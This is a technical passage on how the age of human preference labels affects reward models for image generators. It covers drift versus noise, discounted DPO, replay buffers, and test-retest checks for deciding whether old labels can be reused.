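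Combining several older rewards didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained FLUX.2 with an earlier recipe that used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore in every stage, adding GenEval in one stage and a text-reading test in another. The trained model won only 29% of comparisons with the original when Gemini was the judge, and 40% when GPT-5.4 was.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of a generator trained with the checklists and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator. They had an AI judge check each picture for these faults and cancel any positive preference reward if it found either. With the Arena model, this gave a win rate of 0.635 as judged by Gemini, compared with 0.526 when pictures instead earned a bonus for avoiding the faults. Unlike a cancelled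 reward, a bonus gives the generator another score to exploit.

Reinforcement learning also changes the images a generator produces, so even labels collected last month may not cover its output by the end of training.

### More labels or newer labels?

The Arena reward model improved with more votes. Ban and colleagues saved it at several points during training, used each saved version to train FLUX.2 with both checklists, and had Gemini judge the results.

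| Votes used | Win rate over the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. Such win rates have intervals of about ±2.5 points, and each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be chance. PickScore, trained on roughly 500,000 labels from 2023, reached 0.581 in the same setting. By Gemini's verdicts, it performed between the Arena models trained on 10,000 and 100,000 recent votes. PickScore beat even the Arena model trained on all its votes when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

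Neither result isolates the effect of the labels' age, because the two reward models differ in many other ways. The details of how PickScore was built come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

| | PickScore | Arena reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the labels | 2023 | April 2025 to June 2026 |
| Number of labels | About 500,000 | About 5 million |
| Underlying model | CLIP-H/14 | Qwen3.6-27B, which is much larger |
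| Pictures | Stable Diffusion and related generators | More than 100 generators |
| Labellers | Users of the Pick-a-Pic website | Arena visitors, without careless voters |

A team could isolate the effect of age by training the same reward model on three sets of labels: old choices between old pictures, new choices between the same old pictures, and new choices between new pictures. The prompts, instructions, type of labeller and number of labels would stay the same. If the model does better with new choices between the old pictures than with the old choices, people's judgments have probably changed. If it does better still with choices between new pictures, the extra gain comes from image shift.

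The team would then train a generator several times with each reward model and have people compare the results. Detecting a difference of three percentage points in win rate would take roughly 4,000 human votes for each reward model. The team should also test the preference reward without the checklists, because they can hide differences between labels.

A cheaper version could use Arena's votes to fit one reward model to votes from the first few months and another to the same number from the last few, then test both on the newest generators. This would not separate the effects of image shift from those of changes in the voters' standards, but it would hold the site, the underlying model and the number of labels constant.

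### Photographs instead of old choices

Some researchers think that people's choices between old AI pictures are a poor guide, whichever reward model is used. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show examples of preferred images from Pick-a-Pic that have visible distortions and unnatural colours. They argue that a generator trained on such pairs learns little about what a good picture looks like, and can improve one quality, such as smoothness, while making pictures less realistic.

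The paper's alternative starts with 512 professional photographs. Software finds the most eye-catching part of each one, and an old version of Stable Diffusion redraws that part, usually making it worse. The photograph counts as the winner and the altered copy as the loser, so nobody has to label the pair. Training first moves the generator towards the photographs in general, then teaches it to favour each photograph over its altered copy.

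They compared this with Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator directly on preference pairs. For the comparison, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 score | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

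In a study with 60 prompts, the 18 participants also preferred the generator trained on photographs. The old pairs improved both preference scores but lowered measured image quality, which fits the researchers' criticism.

The training method changed along with the data, so the comparison doesn't show that old pictures are useless. Chen and colleagues applied their own method to pictures from Pick-a-Pic, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The HPSv3 score rose from 5.98 without training to 7.85 with these pictures and 7.33 with photographs. Image quality was better with photographs, at 3.96 against 3.68. Much of the gain in preference scores therefore seems to come from the method, while photographs help more with realism.

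The HPSv3 score may also favour this approach, because the photographs came from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3. The method still relies on old human judgments, because Chen and colleagues chose the 512 photographs that PickScore rated highest from a dataset already filtered with an aesthetic predictor.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The LAION aesthetic predictor shows how long old ratings can remain in use. It scores a picture from 1 to 10 without using a prompt. Christoph Schuhmann made it in 2022 for LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and developers used it to select training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* traces the predictor's training ratings to three sources.

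| Source | Who gave the ratings | When | Images | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 2002–2012 | 255,530 photographs | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 294 AI enthusiasts | 2022 | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 18 volunteers | 2022 | 26,730 images from the web | 1.5 |

About 60% of the images were contest photographs with ratings at least ten years old. The AI-generated images had newer ratings, but most had only one rating each, and 50 people supplied 87% of the ratings. Schuhmann chose the predictor's design and the mix of data partly by looking at the results, so his taste also influenced the predictor.

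An audit in the same paper found that the predictor favours realistic pictures. The predictor scored 208 of 214 paintings by the cityscape painter Édouard Cortès at 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality, but only one of 762 works by Picasso. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached the threshold, and none came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. In LAION's dataset, pictures were more likely than average to reach the threshold if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men.

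These biases don't show that the ratings have aged, because the predictor learned mainly from photographs and would probably have ranked Picasso just as low in 2022. Some score differences may also have other causes, since several of the low-scoring museum departments contain mostly objects rather than paintings, and portraits of women may differ from other pictures in lighting or composition. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) criticizes earlier audits on this point and tests the LAION predictor and three other scorers by changing attributes within a single image.

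The results in *HPSv3* come closer to testing the effect of label age. Although the predictor was trained mostly on photographs from before 2013, it matched 76.8% of people's choices on the older pictures, more than ImageReward did. On the newer pictures it matched 59.9%. The old ratings used to train it apparently still helped to separate good pictures from bad ones when the differences were large.

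Schuhmann invited others to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a new one by January 2026. The existing predictor has also influenced newer labels. The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from pictures that it had selected, and Pick-a-Pic's voters then chose between pictures from Stable Diffusion and related generators. If the predictor had filtered out a style that those voters would have liked, neither their choices nor new judgments of the same pairs could reveal that preference, because the style would be missing from the pictures.

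## Training on labels of different ages

Teams that have collected labels for a year often train on all of them together, so a choice from January counts as much as one from December. This works well if the labels differ only by noise. If preferences have drifted, the January labels can teach the model to favor options people no longer prefer, and adding more old labels makes the problem worse.

### Random errors weaken a preference

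Suppose people choose picture A over picture B with probability p, and a fraction e of the stored choices, at random, name the wrong winner. The share of labels favouring A is then

e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below one half, this share is above 50% whenever p is, so the order of the pictures survives.

A team needs more labels when some are wrong. If a fraction e are wrong, the expected share's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so near an even choice the team needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to see the preference equally clearly. For example, if people choose A 55% of the time, 400 correct labels put the expected share two standard errors above 50%. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the expected share falls to 53% and the team needs about 1,100 labels, or 2.8 times as many. If a tenth are wrong, it needs 1.6 times as many.

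A team that knows its error rate can correct for it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on people's choices without first fitting a reward model, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adapts it to labels with random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected penalty for each choice:

[(1 − e) × penalty for the stored choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

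If the error rate e is 0.2, training multiplies the penalty for the stored choice by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the penalty for the opposite choice. Over many labels this cancels the bias, but it can't restore lost information. At an error rate of 50%, the denominator 1 − 2e is zero and the labels carry no information.

Label noise lowers quality when the number of labels stays the same. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a small language model trained on text preferences with some labels flipped. Against a model trained on clean labels, the model trained with ordinary DPO won 50.0% of the time with no flips, and 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of the time with three increasingly noisy versions of the data.

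### Drift can change the winner

In the earlier example of people who tired of gloss, the chance of choosing glossy picture A over picture B fell from 73% to 45%. With nine old choices for every new one, A's share of all the labels is 70%. Doubling the number of old choices would only increase the model's confidence that A is better. A's combined share falls below 50% only if old choices make up less than about 18% of the labels.

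Old labels can still be useful if the change is small and new labels are scarce. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often people now choose glossy pictures, and has m old choices and n new ones. Adding the old choices reduces chance error but pulls the estimate towards the old preference. For shares near 50%, including them lowers the average squared error if

change in the share < 0.5 × √(1/m + 1/n)

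The more new labels a team has, the less drift it can accept in the old ones. With 900 old choices and 100 new ones, the old ones help unless the share of people choosing a given option has moved by more than about 5 percentage points. With 90,000 old choices and 10,000 new ones, the old ones do harm once that share has moved by about half a percentage point.

Noise corrections don't solve this problem, even when they allow for some pairs being more prone to error than others. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. It ignores a label when that probability is 50% and can reverse it when the probability is higher. If most of the labels are old, such a method could treat the new choices as errors.

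Studies that follow real people over time are rare, and the best one here uses written descriptions instead of pictures. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and on average people changed their answers to them 6% to 20% of the time.

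The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on that person's later choices. For the 153 least stable people, the model's error rate rose over time in three of four tests. Constant noise would have kept the error rate level, so the increase suggests that some people's priorities changed, though it could also have happened because people became more careless.

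Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight if the change is genuine, and using noise-resistant training if it is random. They also found that it is often impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the factor they considered most important, which could mean that their views had settled or that they were tired.

### Scores from different periods

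Pooling old scores with new ones also causes a problem, because people may have become stricter about everything. In their analysis of Arena votes, Chen and colleagues warn that pooling absolute judgments from several periods, or applying one fixed quality threshold to them, mixes different standards. Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. A team needs the current standard to learn what satisfies users today, but needs a consistent standard to track progress over time.

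One solution is to turn scores into choices before combining labels from different dates. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this for people who score an AI agent's behaviour in real time. It assumes that a person's standard stays the same for windows of about five seconds, and compares every pair of the ten scores in each window, which gives up to 45 choices. A difference of less than 5% of the score range counts as no preference.

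An image team could similarly compare scores that one person gave in one session to pictures with the same prompt. If that person was strict in January and lenient in October, the comparisons from both months would still be usable. This corrects for changes in overall strictness, but not for changes in which qualities people care about.

### Non-stationary DPO

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of DPO for preferences that change over time. It uses the Bradley–Terry model but lets each output's score change with the time t, so r_A and r_B become r_A(t) and r_B(t).

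The method doesn't estimate separate scores for every past period. It fits only the scores that apply now, at time T, and multiplies the penalty for each stored choice by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Choices from the latest period have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.9, choices one period older have a weight of 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The same weights also work for training a separate reward model.

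Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified model, in which an output's score is a weighted sum of d known features. They assume that people's true weights move by no more than a known total, B, over the whole period, though they can move at any speed. They also assume that every period has enough labels and that the original generator's outputs are varied enough. The trained generator's expected reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than

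d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels. It shrinks as labels accumulate only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of their number. If taste keeps changing at a constant rate, collecting labels for longer does not improve the guarantee.

The theorem sets γ to 1 − √(B / dT), so with the same features and number of periods, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 would suit nine times as much drift. In practice, a team doesn't know the amount of drift, B.

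### The drift in the experiments was artificial

In all their experiments, Son and colleagues created the drift themselves, and none of the data involved pictures.

| Data | How the researchers changed the preferences |
|---|---|
| Artificial choices over 100 periods | The weights of the features shifted during the middle third |
| Answers to survey questions | American opinions gradually gave way to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones |
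| Chatbot answers from UltraFeedback | One reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones |
| Chatbot answers from Helpful Harmless | The labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety |

In these conditions, discounting predicted more than 60% of current choices correctly with the survey answers, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. With chatbot answers, its advantage reached 20 points when the change was large and recent.

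But these changes were extreme. In the UltraFeedback tests, discounting beat ordinary DPO only when more than 70% of the pairs had a different winner. Otherwise, the two did about equally well. For taste to change that much, people would have to reject most of the pictures they used to prefer. Arena's relative judgments showed no overall trend in 2024, so a typical image team might gain much less from discounting.

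Discounting also matched ordinary DPO in a test without drift. With γ at 0.95 over 100 periods, the weights left the equivalent of about 39 periods of labels. The 10,000 training labels were probably more than the task needed, and a team with fewer could lose accuracy by discounting.

Much of the later work on methods also relies on simulation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists changing preferences as a direction for future research. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences gradually reverse until they like best what they once liked least. When 75% of users changed this way, its method finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one.

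*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) includes real human decisions and uses people's response times to adapt a reward model to new preferences. It focuses on people whose preferences were missing from the training data, which is a different problem from one person's preferences changing over time.

### What discounting costs

Suppose a team has twelve monthly batches of equal size. The number of equally weighted batches that would give the same precision is

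(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The last column of the table assumes that people chose A 73% of the time for the first six months and 45% of the time since.

| Weighting | Weight of oldest batch | Equivalent batches | Increase in chance error | Estimated share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 12 | None | 59% |
| Monthly factor of 0.9 | 0.31 | 10.6 | 6% | 55% |
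| Monthly factor of 0.7 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 48% | 48% |
| Last six months only | 0 | 6 | 41% | 45% |
| Last three months only | 0 | 3 | 100% | 45% |

A factor of 0.9 guards against slow drift and loses little of the labels' value, but A still wins here, which is the wrong result. A factor of 0.7 produces the right winner but loses more than half the labels' value. It makes sense if the team has plenty of labels and good evidence of a recent change. Without such evidence, a team short of labels is better off weighting them equally.

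The six-month window does best in this example because it starts at the date of the change. In Son and colleagues' artificial data, the best window also covered exactly the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting choices, and a much shorter one slowed training. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

Discounting does nothing for a dataset collected all at once. If all 200,000 choices are nine months old, they all get the same weight. When labels differ in age, discounting can help with image shift as well as drift, because newer labels usually come with newer pictures.

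### Four batches of real labels

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on real labels collected over several months, though for chatbot conversations. Meta's developers trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels available by a certain date. The table shows, for one type of conversation, how often each model agreed with each batch of labels.

| Labels used, up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
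|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did poorly on labels collected after its training data. For a second type of conversation, where people chatted with the system as they labelled, the September model was right 50% to 51% of the time on later batches, about as often as guessing. But adding new labels to the training data hardly reduced accuracy on the old ones. This suggests that people had not reversed their preferences about similar answers, because learning reversed preferences should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones.

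The developers credit their consistent labelling instructions. Changes in the chatbot and its conversations are more likely than changes in people to have caused the poor results on new batches, but the data can't separate the two causes. A large reward model might also learn different preferences for answers from different chatbot versions. The developers didn't train any model on the newest batch alone, so the results show that the old labels did little harm, but not that they helped.

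### What a replay buffer can refresh

A replay buffer also mixes data of different ages, usually from a single training run. Its entries can contain several kinds of information, which become outdated for different reasons.

| Stored information | Why it becomes outdated | How to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Users want different things | Collect new prompts |
| Output | The generator has changed | Generate a new output |
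| Probability of the output under the earlier generator | The generator has changed | Keep it, and calculate the current probability for comparison |
| Score | The reward model has changed | Run the new reward model on the stored output |
| Human label, if there is one | People have changed | Ask people again |

Computing new scores and probabilities is fairly quick, because the output already exists. Generating new outputs takes longer. *ReFlow* reports that generation takes around 80% of total training time for language models.

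Rescoring a whole buffer goes back to *PEBBLE*, which trained simulated robots in a repeating cycle:

1. The robot acts, and the program adds its actions to the replay buffer.
2. At intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour. The program stores these choices separately.
3. The program trains the reward model on all the stored choices, old and new.
4. It uses the updated reward model to rescore everything in the buffer.
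5. It trains the robot on the rescored buffer.

In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, rescoring significantly improved performance.

Step 4 updates the scores, but step 3 still gives the teacher's first choices as much weight as the latest ones. This did no harm in PEBBLE's main experiments because the teacher was a program with fixed preferences. If a human teacher's taste changed, the team would have to replace, discount or remove the old choices before retraining the reward model.

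Rescoring is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates every stored reward whenever its reward model changes, although its preferences come from a language model rather than from people.

Recomputing old predictions with a newer model isn't always safe, however. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prize-winning robotics contest entry, keeps the success predictions made when the robot acted, because its predictor later trains on those same attempts and its new predictions about them become too extreme to be useful. An image reward model could have the same problem with pictures whose labels it has already learned. PEBBLE's teacher compared only a small part of the buffer, which probably reduced the risk.

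### Replay in current training

Old outputs can harm training even if their scores are correct. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Training adjusts for an output's age with a ratio, ρ, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. As the two models grow apart, a few outputs get very large ratios and most get ratios near zero. The stored outputs are then worth only

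n / (1 + variance of ρ)

outputs from the current model. If the variance is 3, for example, 1,000 stored outputs are worth 250 new ones.

The researchers prove that this number has a limit that falls exponentially as the models diverge. They then assume that the models diverge at a steady rate, and multiply each stored output's priority by e^(−age/τ), where age is the number of training steps since the model produced it and τ sets how fast the priority falls. This resembles the discount in non-stationary DPO, but measures age in training steps instead of months. Prioritized replay with this discount gave better results than fresh outputs alone on tasks such as puzzles and search questions. Without the discount, prioritized replay made results worse.

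Other methods for language models also limit the age of stored outputs or mix them with fresh ones. Yoo and colleagues keep all the fresh outputs in each batch and add stored ones that performed much better or worse than average. ReFlow combines fresh and replayed outputs and trains up to 2.06 times as fast as comparable systems, with similar or better results. In the ReFlow experiments, simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's outputs slowed learning and made the final model worse.

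*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) shows that even a full archive can be useful if the training method changes. Repeating the original reinforcement learning on stored outputs usually made the model collapse. Training a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate those outputs in the order they were created, without separating right answers from wrong ones, recovered the original performance.

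Deleting the scores from an archive may not remove the preferences behind them. If an image generator was trained to score highly on an old reward model, its later pictures will reflect what that model scored highly. A new generator trained to imitate those pictures could pick up the same preferences.

*QF3* (2026) tests replay on image generation by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to get higher scores from PickScore, with 128 new images generated in each of 24 rounds. One version trained only on the current round's images. Another sampled evenly from the latest 1,024 images, and a third favoured newer ones, with about half its samples coming from the current round.

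The three versions reached similar PickScore values but produced different-looking pictures. Using only current images produced more uniform close-ups. Sampling evenly from the larger buffer kept the compositions varied, but colour and lighting fluctuated more during training. Favouring newer images kept the look steadier while preserving some variety. These are impressions from a few example pictures, and nobody measured which version people preferred.

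### Old outputs and old labels

Outputs and labels can become outdated separately. A nine-month-old picture that someone judged yesterday has a current label, even if the generator no longer makes pictures like it.

QF3, by contrast, calculates a new PickScore reward at every training step. The pictures are new, but their scores still depend on choices people made in 2023.

| Work | What became outdated | Where the preferences or rewards came from |
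|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Outputs and their scores | Mostly a program with fixed preferences |
| ReFlow, Yoo and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | Outputs | Mainly maths problems and other tasks with a clear goal |
| QF3 | Outputs | PickScore, which stayed the same |
| Son and colleagues | Labels | Artificial changes in preference |
| Keswani and colleagues | Labels | Repeated choices by real people |
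| *CharacterFlywheel* | Outputs, and possibly labels | Real people judging a changing chatbot |

None of these studies varies the age of the outputs independently of the age of the labels from real people. The replay experiments can help a team decide how many training steps to keep a picture, but not how many months to rely on a person's preference label.

### Four ways to deal with old labels

| Remedy | Main cost | Main risk |
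|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Some of the old labels' value | A large, recent change is only partly corrected |
| Sliding window | All labels from before the cut-off | Rare subjects disappear from the data |
| Fine-tuning the old reward model | A modest number of new labels | The model forgets old lessons or misses changes the new labels don't cover |
| Starting again | A full set of new labels | The new dataset is too small, and the team loses old labels that still hold |

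Discounting and sliding windows take little extra work if a team already has labels from several periods, but both rely on age to identify outdated labels. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this assumption in simulations by measuring how often an outdated record is older than a current one. The measure is 1 if age separates them perfectly and 0.5 if age is uninformative. For taste, age would be a poor guide if a style came back into fashion, or if people changed their minds about gloss but still disliked malformed hands just as much.

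A sliding window is easier to explain and audit, but its cut-off is abrupt. In one simulation, *RIE-Greedy* (2026) keeps only the latest month and a half of data, which left 4,500 observations, to match how often a real email campaign refreshes its data. An image team with a window that short might have almost no labels for unusual requests, such as technical diagrams, and its reward model would have to generalize from other subjects.

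Fine-tuning works best when the team knows what has changed. If the only change is that people like gloss less, the team can keep the old reward model and add a correction for gloss. About 400 choices between pictures that differ mainly in gloss would be enough to detect a shift from 50% to 55%, but they would not detect a change in how people judge lettering.

Adjusting the whole reward model on a few new labels is riskier, because a large model can fit them closely and lose some of what it had learned. Mixing old labels into the training reduces this risk. In *CharacterFlywheel*, models trained on old and new labels together kept their accuracy on the old ones. But old labels can also teach the model outdated preferences, so the team should leave out or give less weight to labels where people have clearly changed their minds.

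Starting again is the only one of the four options that completely removes the old labels' influence, and only if the team also starts from a model that wasn't trained on them. It is also by far the most expensive. Collecting a smaller set of new labels would be cheaper, but if the drift is mild, the extra noise could outweigh the benefit of removing it. The new labels will also age, so a team that doesn't record their dates will face the same problem later.

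## How to check an old set of labels before reuse

Which remedy to use depends on how many of the 200,000 old choices still match what people prefer. A team can estimate this by having people judge a few thousand pairs again, some after a few days and others after the full nine months. Comparing how often people repeat their original choice at each interval helps to separate noise from drift.

School testing has a similar check. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has its current scorers rescore a pool of student answers from an earlier assessment to see whether scoring has stayed consistent.

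### Who should judge which pairs

| Group | Who judges | Which pairs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | Returning labellers | 1,000 old pairs that someone else labelled, with a repeat after a few days | Noise |
| Full gap | Returning labellers | 1,000 old pairs that they labelled themselves nine months ago | Noise and drift |
| New labellers | People new to the project | The same 1,000 full-gap pairs, with two people per pair | Differences between new and returning labellers |
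| Current outputs | New and returning labellers | 1,000 pairs from the current generator, with a repeat after a few days | Image shift |

This takes about 7,000 judgments, or 3.5% of the original number. The team should draw the old pairs at random and mix the short-gap and full-gap pairs in the same sessions. It needs records of who labelled each pair so that it can give people their own old pairs.

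The team should use the same instructions, answer options and page layout as nine months ago. NCES, the agency that publishes NAEP's statistics, gives no cross-year agreement for the 2011 writing test because students took it on a computer for the first time. The team should still randomize which side of the screen each picture appears on each time. Smith and Stephenson point out that people can repeat a false answer, and someone who always clicks on the left-hand picture would seem perfectly consistent if the pictures never swapped sides.

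A gap of a few days before repeating the questions is a compromise between limiting real changes in preference and reducing the effect of memory. In *MARTER*, a paper on choices between gambles, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) recommend presenting each choice twice in one session, mixed with others. They treat reversals within a session as errors because real preferences are unlikely to change that fast. But Valera warns in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that memory can make answers look too reliable even after a few days.

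If returning labellers have changed their minds, new labellers' choices help explain why. If the newcomers agree with the returning labellers' new choices, taste has probably changed more widely. If they agree with the old choices, labelling may have changed the returning labellers, and the old labels may be a better guide to what users like.

The team needs dozens of new annotators, because one unusual person's labels can look like drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a study of text, agreement fell to 39% when a new annotator joined two returning ones. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

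### Estimating the noise

Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair, and each choice matches it with probability p. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the repeat rate without drift is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

People repeated 68% of their preferences between chatbot answers after three days, although they could also call the answers about equal. If people repeat their choices at that rate, p is (1 + √0.36) / 2, or 0.8, so one choice in five differs from the person's settled preference even though nobody's taste has changed.

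### Adding drift

Now suppose that a share d of settled preferences have reversed over nine months. Where the preference is the same, the old and new choices agree with probability a. Where it has reversed, they agree only if exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 1 − a. The repeat rate over the full gap is therefore

b = (1 − d)a + d(1 − a) = a − d(2a − 1)

and the share of reversed preferences is

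d = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

If people repeat 61% of their choices after nine months, d is 0.07 / 0.36, or about 19%. Without the short-gap group, a team would know only that people had changed 39% of their answers.

If the team treats the 0.36 as exact, the 95% range for d with 1,000 pairs in each group is roughly 8% to 31%. A more careful calculation gives 9% to 29%. Both calculations treat every choice as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the real range is wider. The team can allow for this by resampling whole labellers instead of single choices when it calculates the range.

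If remembered answers had raised the short-gap rate from 65% to 68%, the true figure for d would be 0.04 / 0.30, or 13%.

The formula also assumes that people were equally careful on both occasions. The same agreement rates of 68% and 61% would result if nobody's preferences had changed but the old labellers had been in a hurry, and so chose the option they preferred only 68% of the time instead of 80%. Only repeat labels collected nine months ago could rule this out.

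Under either explanation, an old label matches the person's current preference about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a new label. If the mismatches are random, about 2.7 old labels are worth one new one, so the 200,000 old choices are worth about 75,000 new ones.

The mismatches may not be random, so the team should also check which way people switched. Suppose 300 of the full-gap pairs contain one glossy picture, and people changed their choice on 117 of them. If noise were the only cause and equally large both times, about half the switches should favour the glossy picture. A split of 78 away from gloss and 39 towards it would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the old labels would be biased towards gloss.

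### Near-ties

No single value of p fits every pair, because people repeat their choices on near-ties only about half the time, however much time has passed. A small change in taste is also more likely to reverse a slight preference than a strong one.

In this invented example, half the pairs involve strong preferences and half involve slight ones:

| Preference | Short-gap repeats | Full-gap repeats | Share reversed |
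|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 77% | 5% |
| Slight | 56% | 51.2% | 40% |
| All pairs together | 68% | 64.1% | 11% by the formula |

The true average is 22.5%, twice what the formula gives when all pairs are pooled. A reversal on a slight preference barely changes the repeat rate, so the formula gives strong preferences five times as much weight as slight ones.

To split the results by strength of preference, the team can ask raters how much better the chosen picture is. The question should come on a separate page after the choice, so that the original layout stays the same. Because the old records may not include strength, the team should sort pairs in both groups by the answer given at the first new judgment.

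With 500 strong and 500 slight pairs in each group, the estimate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points for strong preferences, but only to within about 50 points for slight ones, which is too imprecise to be useful. A team could reasonably base its decision on the strong preferences and give the slight ones little weight in training.

### Three rounds of scores

Scores require a different method, which the sociologist David Heise described in 1969. It uses three rounds of measurement to separate the reliability of the scores from the stability of people's preferences.

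Suppose the same people score the same pictures in January, May and October. The team subtracts each person's average for the round, so that harsh and generous labellers don't distort the results, then calculates the three correlations:

January–May = reliability × stability from January to May

May–October = reliability × stability from May to October

January–October = reliability × both stabilities

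Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability. If the correlations are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.54, or 0.67. Stability from January to October is 0.54 / 0.67, or 0.81. With the same first two correlations, the January–October correlation would be 0.60 if noise alone lowered the correlations, and 0.36 if the scores contained no noise.

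The gaps need not be equal. A team that has only nine-month-old scores can run one round now and another some weeks later.

Valera gives an example in which most of the change in scores was real. Seventy-four adults took a test before a course on family planning, just after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, but Heise's method estimated the test's reliability at 0.98. The correlation was low mainly because people had learned different amounts, not because the test measured poorly.

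The method relies on three main assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail with pictures |
|---|---|
| Scores are equally reliable in every round | Labellers hurry through one round |
| Errors in different rounds are unrelated | People remember a mistaken score and repeat it |
| January's taste affects October's only through May's | Someone tires of gloss by May but likes it again by October |

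The third assumption can fail badly. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the method to 265 items in an American survey, with two years between rounds. Attitude questions had an average reliability of 0.66, but one item had an estimate of 10.0, far above the maximum of 1. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession distorted the employment results, because people who had jobs in 2006 but lost them by 2008 may have found work again more easily than others.

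Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) notes that the model predicts retest correlations will eventually fall towards zero. That seems unlikely for pictures, since people will probably always dislike some faults.

The result is also sensitive to small errors in the correlations. A January–October correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.54 would give a stability of 0.69, and 0.58 would give 0.93. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that estimates can vary widely between samples, and that even minor failures of the third assumption can bias them heavily.

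A team should therefore check the reliability another way. MATILDA's *Reliability for single item measures* describes repeating a question after only a few others and taking half the average squared difference between the two answers as the noise variance. If the average squared difference is 0.8 and the scores have a variance of 1.2, the noise variance is 0.4 and the reliability is 1 − 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.67. A reliability much higher than the one from Heise's method would suggest that people remembered their answers.

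### Choosing anchor items

Heise's method relies on correlations, so it can't show whether people have become stricter overall. To measure that, the team needs anchor items.

The anchors should range from poor to very good and cover the main subjects, styles and generators in the old set. Pictures that nearly everyone scored 1 or 5 are less useful, because their scores can move in only one direction. The team also shouldn't choose a picture because of one unusually high or low old score, since that score is probably partly luck.

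Exam designers face a similar problem when they repeat some questions to compare two versions of an exam. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker's *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints* suggests that the repeated questions need not match the exam's mix of content and difficulty exactly if the exam measures a single ability. How much people like a picture depends on several qualities, so a team should be more careful to keep its anchors representative.

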